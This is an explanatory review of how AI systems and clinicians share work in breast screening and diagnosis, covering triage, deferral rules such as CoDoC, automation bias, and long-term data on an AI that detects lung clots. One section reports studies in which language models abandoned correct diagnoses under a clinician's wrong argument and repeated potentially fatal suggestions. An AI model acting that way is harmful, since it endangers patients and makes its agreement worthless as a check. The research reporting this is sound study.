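With triage, an image that gets a low AI score has one reader instead of two. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, that error also removes the second reader, who might have caught it. If the remaining reader misses the cancer too, nobody disputes the result, no arbitrator sees the image, and the records show an ordinary clear screen.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one person would have read the images of the other 12.9%, which is about 65 cancers per 100,000 women at the detection rate of MASAI's control group.

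In the Norwegian screening records discussed earlier, a single reader would have missed about 12% of all screen-detected cancers. If that share also held for low-scoring cancers, triage would miss about eight cancers per 100,000 women. But low-scoring cancers are probably also harder for people to see. In the worst case, only one of the two original readers flagged each of them, so a single reader would miss half, or about 32 per 100,000. Both numbers are small next to the 140 additional cancers per 100,000 detected at screening in MASAI's AI group. The more often people and the AI overlook the same cancers, the closer a service comes to the worst case.

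Removing one of the readers would have changed little for the 55% of interval cancers with scores from 1 to 9, because two people had already cleared all the women who had them. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers, which would halve the number of these cancers that get only one reader. It did no better than the old version on interval cancers.

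Triage also changes what a service can learn from its disagreement rate. When two people read every image, a radiologist who often misses what colleagues see shows up in the arbitration records. With triage, nine in ten images cannot produce a disagreement between two people, so the rate per 1,000 women can fall even if readers agree no more often than before. The remaining comparisons between readers all come from the images with the highest AI scores.

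### When to pass a case to a clinician

Deferral goes further than setting the number of readers, because the AI decides some cases itself. A rule for choosing those cases requires an estimate of the harm from each kind of mistake.

Let p be the chance of cancer among women with a given AI score, M the cost of a missed cancer and F the cost of a needless recall. If the AI clears these women, its expected cost per woman is pM. If it recalls them, the cost is (1 − p)F. Suppose a clinician would miss a share m of the cancers and needlessly recall a share f of the women without cancer. The clinician's expected cost is:

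p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

The AI passes the case on when the cost of its own best decision exceeds the clinician's.

For example, suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 100 units and a needless recall as a loss of one, and the clinician misses 20% of cancers and needlessly recalls 5% of healthy women. The table shows the losses for 10,000 women at each of two scores.

| | Low score: 2 in 10,000 have cancer | Middling score: 200 in 10,000 have cancer |
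|---|---|---|
| AI's best decision | clear everyone | recall everyone |
| AI's cost | 2 missed cancers × 100 = 200 | 9,800 needless recalls × 1 = 9,800 |
| Clinician's cost | 0.4 missed cancers × 100 + 500 needless recalls = 540 | 40 missed cancers × 100 + 490 needless recalls = 4,490 |
| Who should decide | the AI | the clinician |

At the low score, the clinician would find, on average, more than one of the two cancers, but the harm from 500 needless recalls would outweigh the benefit. At the middling score, recalling everyone would be wasteful and clearing everyone would be dangerous, so these cases need a reader who can tell which women are likely to have cancer.

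Both answers change if M, the cost of a missed cancer, is 1,000 units instead of 100. At the low score, the AI's cost rises to 2,000 and the clinician's to 900, so a person should now read the image. At the middling score, recalling everyone still costs 9,800, while the clinician's 40 misses push the cost of a human reading above 40,000, so the AI should now recall everyone. Data can't determine the right value of M, so whoever sets it makes a moral and political choice about which images people read. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the clinician's time, and including it would favour the AI in both cases.

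### Two thresholds and a safety net

A simpler form of deferral, called decision referral, uses two thresholds. The AI treats examinations below the lower threshold as normal and triggers a warning, called the safety net, for those above the upper one. The radiologist reads the examinations in between without seeing the AI's assessment.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* tested this on German records. In the main setting, the researchers chose the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in a separate set of images scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of normal examinations scored below it. They then compared the combination with single radiologists on images from two sites that were not involved in developing the AI. The table includes two of their other settings.

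| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share correctly set aside as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| The AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, set for fewer readings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either because the AI decided only the cases with very high or very low scores, where it was unusually accurate. The radiologist handled the cases on which the AI would have made most of its mistakes.

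However, the test favoured the method. It included only cancers that the programme had found at screening, so it could not show what happens to cancers that both human readers missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal label and every warning. Vara, the company that develops the system, paid for the study.

### CoDoC: learning where to defer

Thresholds chosen on a small sample can work well there by luck and fail on new patients. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, present a way of learning them called CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* a year later. It sits on top of an existing diagnostic AI and needs only that system's scores, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product that it cannot modify. The algorithm works as follows:

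1. Collect past cases with three pieces of information each: the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease.
2. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity. Specificity gets the weight 1 − λ.
3. Estimate how often each score occurs together with each decision by the clinicians, separately for patients with and without the disease. Smooth these estimates so that a few odd cases don't determine the result.
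4. For each score, work out whether handing the case to clinicians would raise the weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity.
5. Defer new cases whose scores fall in the ranges where it would, and let the AI decide the rest.

Take a score z at which the AI would clear the patient. Let r₁(z) be the frequency, among patients with the disease, of this score combined with a recall by the clinicians, and r₀(z) the same frequency among patients without it. Deferring gains the diseased patients whom the clinicians would catch and loses the healthy ones whom they would recall, so it pays when:

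λ × r₁(z) > (1 − λ) × r₀(z)

When the AI would recall the patient, the gain comes from healthy people the clinicians would clear, and the loss comes from diseased people they would clear. This is the cost comparison from the worked example in another form. If 1% of women have cancer, costs of 100 and 1 correspond to a λ of about one half.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to normal double reading with arbitration, one of its settings raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 68.3% and specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the two specificities give a fall of about 20%.

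The claim for deferring to a single reader is weaker. Dvijotham and colleagues write that this arrangement was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. At the setting with that workload, specificity was 96.5%, slightly better than double reading, but sensitivity was 64.4%, which was 3.2 points worse. That loss counts as non-inferior only because the margin was five points.

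Deferral also requires a human and an AI that make different mistakes. The researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It improved three of the systems but not the two most accurate, even when the researchers trained it on the test cases, which should have made success easy. The radiologists were less accurate than these two systems, and the AI's score did not help identify the cases in which the radiologists would have done better.

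Researchers have since adapted the approach to other images. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the AI was better at recognising early damage. Deferral removed the need for 73.7% to 92.0% of radiologists' assessments.

CoDoC's results, like those of the two-threshold simulation, come from applying a new rule to decisions that clinicians had already made. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the tests as hypothetical medical settings. Clinicians who received only the deferred cases would know that each was difficult for the AI, and they might recall more people than they did when they read the same images among thousands of normal ones.

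### Normal labels and warnings in real screening

Eisemann and colleagues observed how radiologists use the AI's labels in daily work. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two people still read every image. In the AI group, at least one of them used Vara's software, which labelled about 59% of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination with a very high AI score, the software showed a warning and outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist could keep or change the decision.

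This warning came up in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 cases (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The panels in Stockholm and Aberdeen, by contrast, dismissed more than 95% of the warnings that came from the AI alone. The German system was far more selective, since only 1.5% of examinations scored high enough to trigger a warning. Its warnings also went to the radiologist who had just cleared the image, sometimes before a colleague gave an opinion.

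Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. The true number is probably lower, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them without help.

After a statistical correction, the study's detection rates were 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the difference depends heavily on the correction. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the images labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This left more cancers in the control group. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to groups of radiologists and kinds of image that appeared often both with and without AI, and several checks supported the method. More than half of the estimated gain was in situ cancers, and the increase in invasive cancers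 was small enough to be due to chance.

The images labelled normal are worth examining closely because they are the ones a service might stop reading. The table shows the published counts as rates.

| Images with a low AI score | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
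| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Readers in the control group found almost twice as many cancers per 1,000 of these images. At their rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. One explanation is automation bias, meaning that a radiologist who sees the word "normal" may look less carefully. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these images, compared with 30 seconds on images without a label. But easy images also take less time, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women. The numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the gap, and the radiologists' choices about which images to read with AI may explain some of it.

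### When no human reads the image

In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues published a feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, on whether AI could set aside normal mammograms. In March 2026, a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot reported a prospective test in 31,301 women. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, examinations that the AI system Transpara classified as low risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

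Human reading fell by 63.6%, more than triage can achieve when at least one person reads every image. Compared with standard double reading, the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer. Both rates rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays.

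The local rules may have contributed to the recalls. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that the programme in Córdoba has no arbitration, so a recall by either reader is enough. An arbitration panel might have dismissed some of the extra false alarms. The detection rate can also rise even if the service misses cancers in the unread, low-risk images, because readers with AI marks can find more cancers in the high-risk group. Only follow-up can show how many were missed.

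The case for leaving low-risk images unread begins with how rarely readers find cancer in them. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on normal images. In PRAIM's AI group, two readings for each woman with a normal label came to almost 310,000 readings for 20 cancers, or about 15,500 readings per cancer, compared with about 130 per cancer for the other women.

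People also do some harm when they read these images. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women whose images had a normal label, about 95 for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read those images, recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group and cancer detection 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% higher when every image was read. The estimate does not include cancers that appeared later, because the researchers had not yet followed the women for long enough.

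Some radiologists object that women would not accept a missed cancer if only a machine had a chance to find it. *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer* describes a study in which an AI filtered out negative tomosynthesis examinations and cut the workload by almost 40%. The AI missed four of 459 cancers that radiologists had detected. The result was non-inferior, but the radiologist Liane Philpotts suggested in an editorial on the study that women would find such misses unacceptable.

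Four in 459 is a much lower miss rate than that of a single human reader, so the objection must also rest on responsibility. When two people miss a cancer, the woman still had the examination she was promised, and someone can explain the decision. Elías-Cabot and colleagues themselves called for more work on the legal and ethical issues. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence does not support AI as an autonomous replacement for readers. MASAI's final results do not overturn that conclusion, because every woman in the trial had at least one human reader.

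A service could save time while still having a person read the low-risk images. A French team estimated that triage could remove about 77% of second readings in the national programme. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, only one of 12 additional cancers in the study's data was in the low-risk group. EDITH, the British trial, also has a triage arm. Hovda and colleagues mention that two AI models could in future replace the radiologists for examinations that appear negative, if European rules on human oversight allow it. The second model would protect women only to the extent that it made different mistakes from the first.

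The practical difficulty is noticing when the AI gets worse. In the London live test, the AI's scores drifted upwards, and staff noticed within two weeks because the recall rate jumped. If scores drifted downwards, more cancers would fall below the threshold, but the workload would also drop, which might look like an improvement. Human readers would still catch some of those cancers at screening, but if no one read the images, the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers years later.

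Having people check a small random sample of the unread images is not a useful safeguard, because cancers in this group are too rare. Suppose a service screens 100,000 women a year and leaves 57,000 images unread. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, people reading all of them would find about 13 cancers. A 5% sample would contain fewer than one. To have a good chance of noticing within a year that the number of cancers had doubled, the service would have to read roughly two-thirds of the images it meant to leave unread.

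A programme the size of the UK's could manage with about 40,000 readings a year, less than 4% of its low-risk images. But a sample that size would detect only a nationwide change. If a new X-ray machine lowered the AI's scores at one clinic, the few cancers missed there would barely change the national average.

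## When one clinician and an AI disagree without an arbitrator

Breast screening is unusual in having another person to settle disagreements. With most clinical AI, a single clinician sees the output and makes the final decision. If a radiologist sees no blood clot on a lung scan and the software marks one, the radiologist alone decides which reading is correct, often within minutes.

That makes the radiologist both a party to the disagreement and its judge. Clinicians in this position may hold on to a first impression and dismiss a correct warning, or they may follow the AI when their own judgement was better, which is automation bias. Protecting against one error can make the other more likely.

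### Five possible rules

Hospitals can decide when a clinician sees the AI's answer and what happens after a disagreement. The table lists five rules, some of which a hospital could combine.

| Rule | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician decides first, then sees the AI's answer | A wrong answer from the AI influencing the clinician's first look | Clinicians may be slow to change a decision they have already recorded |
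| The clinician sees the AI's answer from the start | Overlooking something the AI has found | Wrong advice has more influence, and there is no record of what the clinician would have decided alone |
| The clinician must give a reason for overriding the AI | Dismissing warnings without looking at them | Disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, which encourages clinicians to give in |
| A disagreement triggers a second human opinion | One person's blind spot or stubbornness | Staff time, delay, and no protection when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake |
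| The AI drafts a comparison of both views | Overlooking the evidence for the other side | The AI may have copied the clinician's view, so the comparison can show false agreement |

### How far wrong advice can sway a reader

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

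When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell at every level, though less with more experience, to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the very experienced.

These falls are probably larger than a hospital would see. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, and choosing the wrong category does not always change what happens to the patient.

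### Whether it helps to decide first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if radiologists see an AI's findings before or after recording their own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI flagged the findings it classified as present. Eleven radiologists saw these flags from the start, while the other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the flags.

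When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The AI flagged every finding in which it had at least 60% confidence, so the researchers could also compare findings just below and just above that threshold. The radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above, a rise of 28 points. Among those who decided first, the share rose 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They gave nearly all their answers before seeing any flags, so most of their rise must reflect real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the other group are a rough measure of how much the flags influenced those radiologists.

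This influence made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the findings that experts agree on most easily, radiologists who saw the flags from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who decided first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The AI was usually right, so overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at 91% and 90%.

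Deciding first took no extra time in this small experiment, but it made the radiologists reluctant to change their minds. They revised only 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate overall (94%). When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. A rule that lets clinicians decide when to ask for help may therefore work worst among those who have already committed to an answer.

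In the German PRAIM study, by contrast, radiologists who had already cleared a mammogram changed their decision after 48% of the AI's warnings. The AI gave these warnings rarely and only when its score was very high, whereas the veterinary AI disagreed with the radiologists on roughly one finding in eight. The two studies differ in many other ways, but clinicians who decide first may be more willing to reconsider when warnings are rare and strong.

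### Doctors working with a language model

A language model can give reasons for its answer and discuss the case, which might make a disagreement easier to resolve. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) with 70 US doctors, almost all of them internal medicine specialists. The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, with help from a version of GPT-4 given special instructions.

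Twenty-seven doctors could use the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps from the start. The other 43 wrote down their own answers first, then pasted them into the system with the case. In both groups, the system could draft a table comparing the doctor's view with the AI's, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Graders who did not know how the doctors had worked then scored the answers.

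| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Doctors who decided first, after seeing the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer from the start | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer from the start scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval from 1.1 to 16). Among those who decided first, scores on these decisions improved in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and worsened in 12, about 8% of the total. No group had a second attempt without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

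Neither group did better than the AI alone, so the trial does not show that the doctors' judgement improved on the AI's. But the written cases already contained the important facts, which doctors in a clinic have to find out by questioning and examining the patient.

The comparison table was missing in 10% of the cases where the doctor had answered first, and the two opinions in it were often not independent, although the AI had been instructed to analyse the case on its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. A doctor may take agreement in the table as confirmation when the AI has only repeated the doctor's own answer.

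Evidence from live clinics is more reassuring about doctors copying the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepares patients' consultations with specialists. A computer did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not. The two groups also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results make wholesale copying unlikely, but the doctors may have made little use of PreA's output, and comparing whole sets of notes could miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a bad suggestion.

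An AI can also make suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that works this way and reported signs that doctors relied on it too much.

### How a clinician's answer changes the AI's

Some of the same researchers then studied the AI's side of the problem. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, took 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave them to eight language models. They used 21 configurations, most of which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and ran each case 20 times under each of three conditions:

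- The model received only the description of the case.
- It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps.
- It received a list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might wrongly suggest.

In the second and third conditions, the model was instructed to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. The expert's input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the gain was significant in all 21 configurations. The misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, significantly so in 14 configurations. The largest fall was 29.8 points, for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

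The two averages do not show that clinicians' input does more good than harm. The expert's list contained the correct answer, so a model could improve just by copying it. The misleading list only left out the correct answer, with no argument against it, so it was a fairly mild test.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Doctors graded the misleading next steps by potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps, and it requires running the model many times for each patient.

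In another test, the model chose a final diagnosis and a scripted clinician then argued for a different one. GPT-4o accepted every correct argument, but it gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted only about 27% of correct arguments. Most of the models were more likely to accept a correct argument than a wrong one, but those that readily accepted correct arguments often readily accepted wrong ones too.

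Without extra reasoning, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers when it worked alone and 65.1% after misleading input. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident removed this loss without reducing the benefit of expert input, but a clinician who is confidently wrong will not add one.

Lopez and colleagues recommend asking easily swayed models for an answer before telling them what the clinician thinks. But if the clinician reads that answer before forming an opinion, the AI can influence the clinician instead. To avoid both problems, the clinician and the AI would each have to record an answer before seeing the other's.

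Newer models may behave differently, since results varied widely among the ones tested. The cases were also public, so some models' training data may have included them.

### Disagreements about blood clots over five years

Most experiments last a few hours, but clinicians may use the same AI for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI that an American hospital system introduced at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert and a picture of the suspicious area.

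The alert usually arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan but before they had finished the report. This timing falls between deciding before seeing the AI's answer and seeing it from the start. The data do not show what the radiologist thought before the alert. The table converts the published percentages for the 53,880 scans with an AI result into approximate counts.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist diagnosed no clot |
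|---|---|---|
| AI detected a clot | 4,810 | 940 |
| AI detected no clot | 850 | 47,290 |

Radiologists disagreed with the AI on 16% of the scans where it detected a clot and 2% of those where it did not, a difference that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasise. The number of disagreements was similar in the two groups, and the percentages differ mainly because the group without a detected clot was about eight times as large.

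In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots that the AI detected. This share fell to 12% or 13% by the second year and then stayed roughly level. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the AI, perhaps by finding out which of its alerts had been right, or that they began to defer to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and legal liability.

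Researchers would need to know how many of the alerts were false to tell these explanations apart, but the study has no independent verdict on each scan. If 12% were false and radiologists now reject exactly those, they have learned to use the AI well. If 30% were false and radiologists used to reject exactly those, they now accept a false alarm in nearly one in five scans with an alert. Some patients would then take blood thinners, which can cause bleeding, for a clot they do not have.

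The share of scans the AI flagged may also have changed. If it had stayed the same, the fall in rejections should have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate, but it varied so much from month to month that they could have missed a rise of this size. The number of alerts in each year would help settle the question.

Individual radiologists differed widely. In the first year, the 5% who disagreed most each rejected about 65% or more of the clots the AI detected. This figure fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none. Some of this variation is chance, because many radiologists read few of these scans. Among the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest, the median was seven scans in total, and on average fewer than one of those would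 have had an alert.

Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's positive results and male radiologists 18.0%, while experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence moderately often rejected the fewest results. Those who moved the cursor over the AI's picture for 26% of alerts rejected 9% of the clots it flagged, compared with about 19% among both those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45%. The radiologists who looked least may have ignored the AI, while those who looked most may have examined its evidence critically, so a hospital cannot judge how carefully radiologists work from their rejection rate alone.

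Follow-up scans do not show who was right either. Judging by the percentages, only 26 patients whose alert the radiologist had rejected were scanned again within 30 days. In eight of them, the radiologist and the AI then agreed that there was a clot, and in 17 that there was none. Doctors had a reason to scan these patients again, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

The abstract reports no change in mortality, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI was introduced to 5.1% afterwards, more than chance would explain. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so the rise is not evidence that the AI did harm, but the mortality figures are also weak evidence that it was safe.

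### Which cases need a second person

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding the AI would help a hospital tell careful rejections from careless ones. In Aberdeen, for example, such records showed how often reviewers had relied on earlier images. But if only disagreement requires an explanation, a tired clinician can save time by agreeing. Hospitals could reduce this incentive by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

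Clinicians should not give their reasons to a language model that is supposed to provide an independent view. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, a scripted clinician proposed a plausible but wrong diagnosis. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 17% of the time when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, was easier to mislead when the clinician gave no reasons.

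Sending every disagreement to a second person would take less work than one might expect. In the lung study, about 33 of every 1,000 scans would have needed a second reading, close to the 39 per 1,000 cases that one of the London screening centres sent to arbitration with two human readers. At the first year's disagreement rates, 50 to 60 of every 1,000 scans would have needed one.

But this rule stops working if radiologists defer to the AI before they record an opinion, because no disagreement is left to trigger the second reading. Second readings would become rarer as deference grew, and the hospital might take this as a sign that the AI was working well.

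Disagreement may also be a poor guide to where a person's judgement is most useful. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose a method for cases that depend on several separate judgements. An AI rates all of them cheaply, and the method selects a few for a human to check. In the simplest version, the value of checking one judgement is:

β² × V

V is how much human ratings vary in ways the AI's ratings cannot predict. β measures how strongly this unpredicted variation relates to the final outcome. The following invented example shows why V can differ from the size of the disagreement.

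| | Human ratings of three cases | AI ratings | Average gap | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement A | 2, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Judgement B | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The AI disagrees more on judgement A, but its ratings are always exactly three points too high, so a computer can correct them without a human. On judgement B, the average gap is smaller, but the AI gives every case the same rating, so its ratings provide no information about how the cases differ. A human should therefore check B if it matters to the outcome.

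Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with ten aspects to judge. Human ratings of three well-chosen aspects predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as ratings of all ten. Choosing the aspects with the most disagreement worked much worse.

The method has not yet been shown to work on patients. In its test, a language model extracted the human ratings from written reviews. The method chooses questions within a case, whereas CoDoC chooses whole cases. The method needs past cases in which people made every judgement, so a hospital that stops collecting them could not update it when its AI or patients change.

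### What has to replace the arbitrator

A substitute for arbitration first needs two independent opinions. The clinician would have to record a view before seeing the AI's, and the AI would have to answer without seeing the clinician's. With both on record, a hospital can detect disagreements even if the clinician later defers to the AI. It can also count how often the AI corrected a clinician and how often it misled one. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) examines these two rates separately.

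Important disagreements then need a decision by someone who has not already taken a side. The AI can help that person by drafting a comparison of the two opinions, but it cannot replace them, because it wrote one of the opinions and may have adapted it to the other. A second clinician may still wrongly dismiss the AI's warning, as the London arbitrators often did, but has no earlier answer to defend. In emergencies, the first clinician may have to act at once and get a second opinion later. About three-quarters of the lung scans in the AI period came from emergency departments, and a third took place at night.

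The hospital also has to check some cases where the clinician and the AI agree, because the clinician may have deferred to the AI. It could hide the AI's result on a random 2% of scans until the radiologist has finished the report, then show it in case the report needs changing. In the lung study, this would have covered about 1,080 scans, including about 115 where the AI detected a clot. That is enough to tell a rejection rate of 30% from one of 12%. If radiologists still rejected 30% of the clots when they could not see the AI's result but only 12% when they could, the alerts would be changing their decisions. An independent review of the scans could then establish whether those changes were for the better.

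## What a second human contributes that an AI may not

A service that replaces its second reader with an AI still has a human first reader and human arbitrators. Its managers could defend the change by claiming any of three things:

- The new arrangement gives equal results: it finds as many cancers and recalls no more healthy women.
- The AI performs the second reader's task: it judges the same images at least as well as the person it replaces.
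- The remaining human judgement is preserved in kind: readers and arbitrators keep their former abilities, independence and role.

Readers keep their abilities if they could still do the work without the AI, their independence if they form their own opinion of each image, and their role if they still make the decisions they used to make.

### What the studies test

Non-inferiority trials test whether the results are equal. Comparisons between an AI and individual readers test how well the AI does the task. Kelly and colleagues found Google's AI non-inferior to the first reader, the second reader and the final decision after arbitration. Neither design measures whether the judgement of the remaining human readers has changed.

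Studies that use old records cannot detect such a change. Most of the first readers' opinions in the study by Warren and colleagues date from 2016, when a colleague also read every image. The researchers had to assume that people would read the same way if an AI were their only partner, but a claim of preservation in kind depends partly on showing that they would.

A live trial doesn't depend on that assumption, but its totals may still not show that a human reader has become worse, because a good AI can make up for the decline. How much the AI can make up for depends on whether it and the reader miss the same cancers.

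### Errors that the first reader does not make

Let m₁ be the share of cancers that the first reader misses, m₂ the share that the second misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the share of cancers both readers would miss if their errors were unrelated. The second term adds the overlap that arises when the same cancers are hard for both. If each reader misses 20%, the formula becomes 4% + r × 16%. Together they miss 4% of cancers when r is 0 and 12% when r is 0.5. When r is 1, they miss the same 20%, so the second reader finds no additional cancers.

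A less accurate partner can therefore be the better one. If a first reader and a colleague each miss 20% of cancers, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair will miss 12%. If the first reader is instead paired with an AI that misses 30%, but whose misses are unrelated to the reader's, the pair will miss only 6%.

The formula also shows that equal results can hide a loss of ability. If errors are unrelated, two people who each miss 20% of cancers jointly miss 4%. An AI that misses 10% and a person who misses 40% also jointly miss 4%. A trial that counted only the cancers found would report no difference between the pairs, although the human reader had become twice as likely to miss one.

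Kelly and colleagues modelled how many cancers at least one reader would flag, counting all cancers found within 39 months. Their results allow a rough estimate of r. For the second human, the table uses the published 54% miss rate for invasive cancers as a stand-in for the rate for all cancers.

| Pair | Missed by the first reader | Missed by the partner | Missed by both if errors were unrelated | Missed by both in the model | Implied r |
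|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 56% | 54% | 30% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Human and AI | 56% | 46% | 26% | 41% | 0.6 |

On these figures, the AI was more accurate than the second human and less likely to repeat the first reader's misses. Both values of r are high partly because some of the later cancers left no visible sign on the image, so nobody could have flagged them. The human pairs also had less chance to differ, because second readers at four of the five services could see the first reader's opinion. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* calls the first human reading "the only guaranteed independent read" at all its sites.

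But the comparison favours the AI, because it counts cancers as detected even when the AI marked the wrong place. These accidental detections make the AI's errors look less like a person's.

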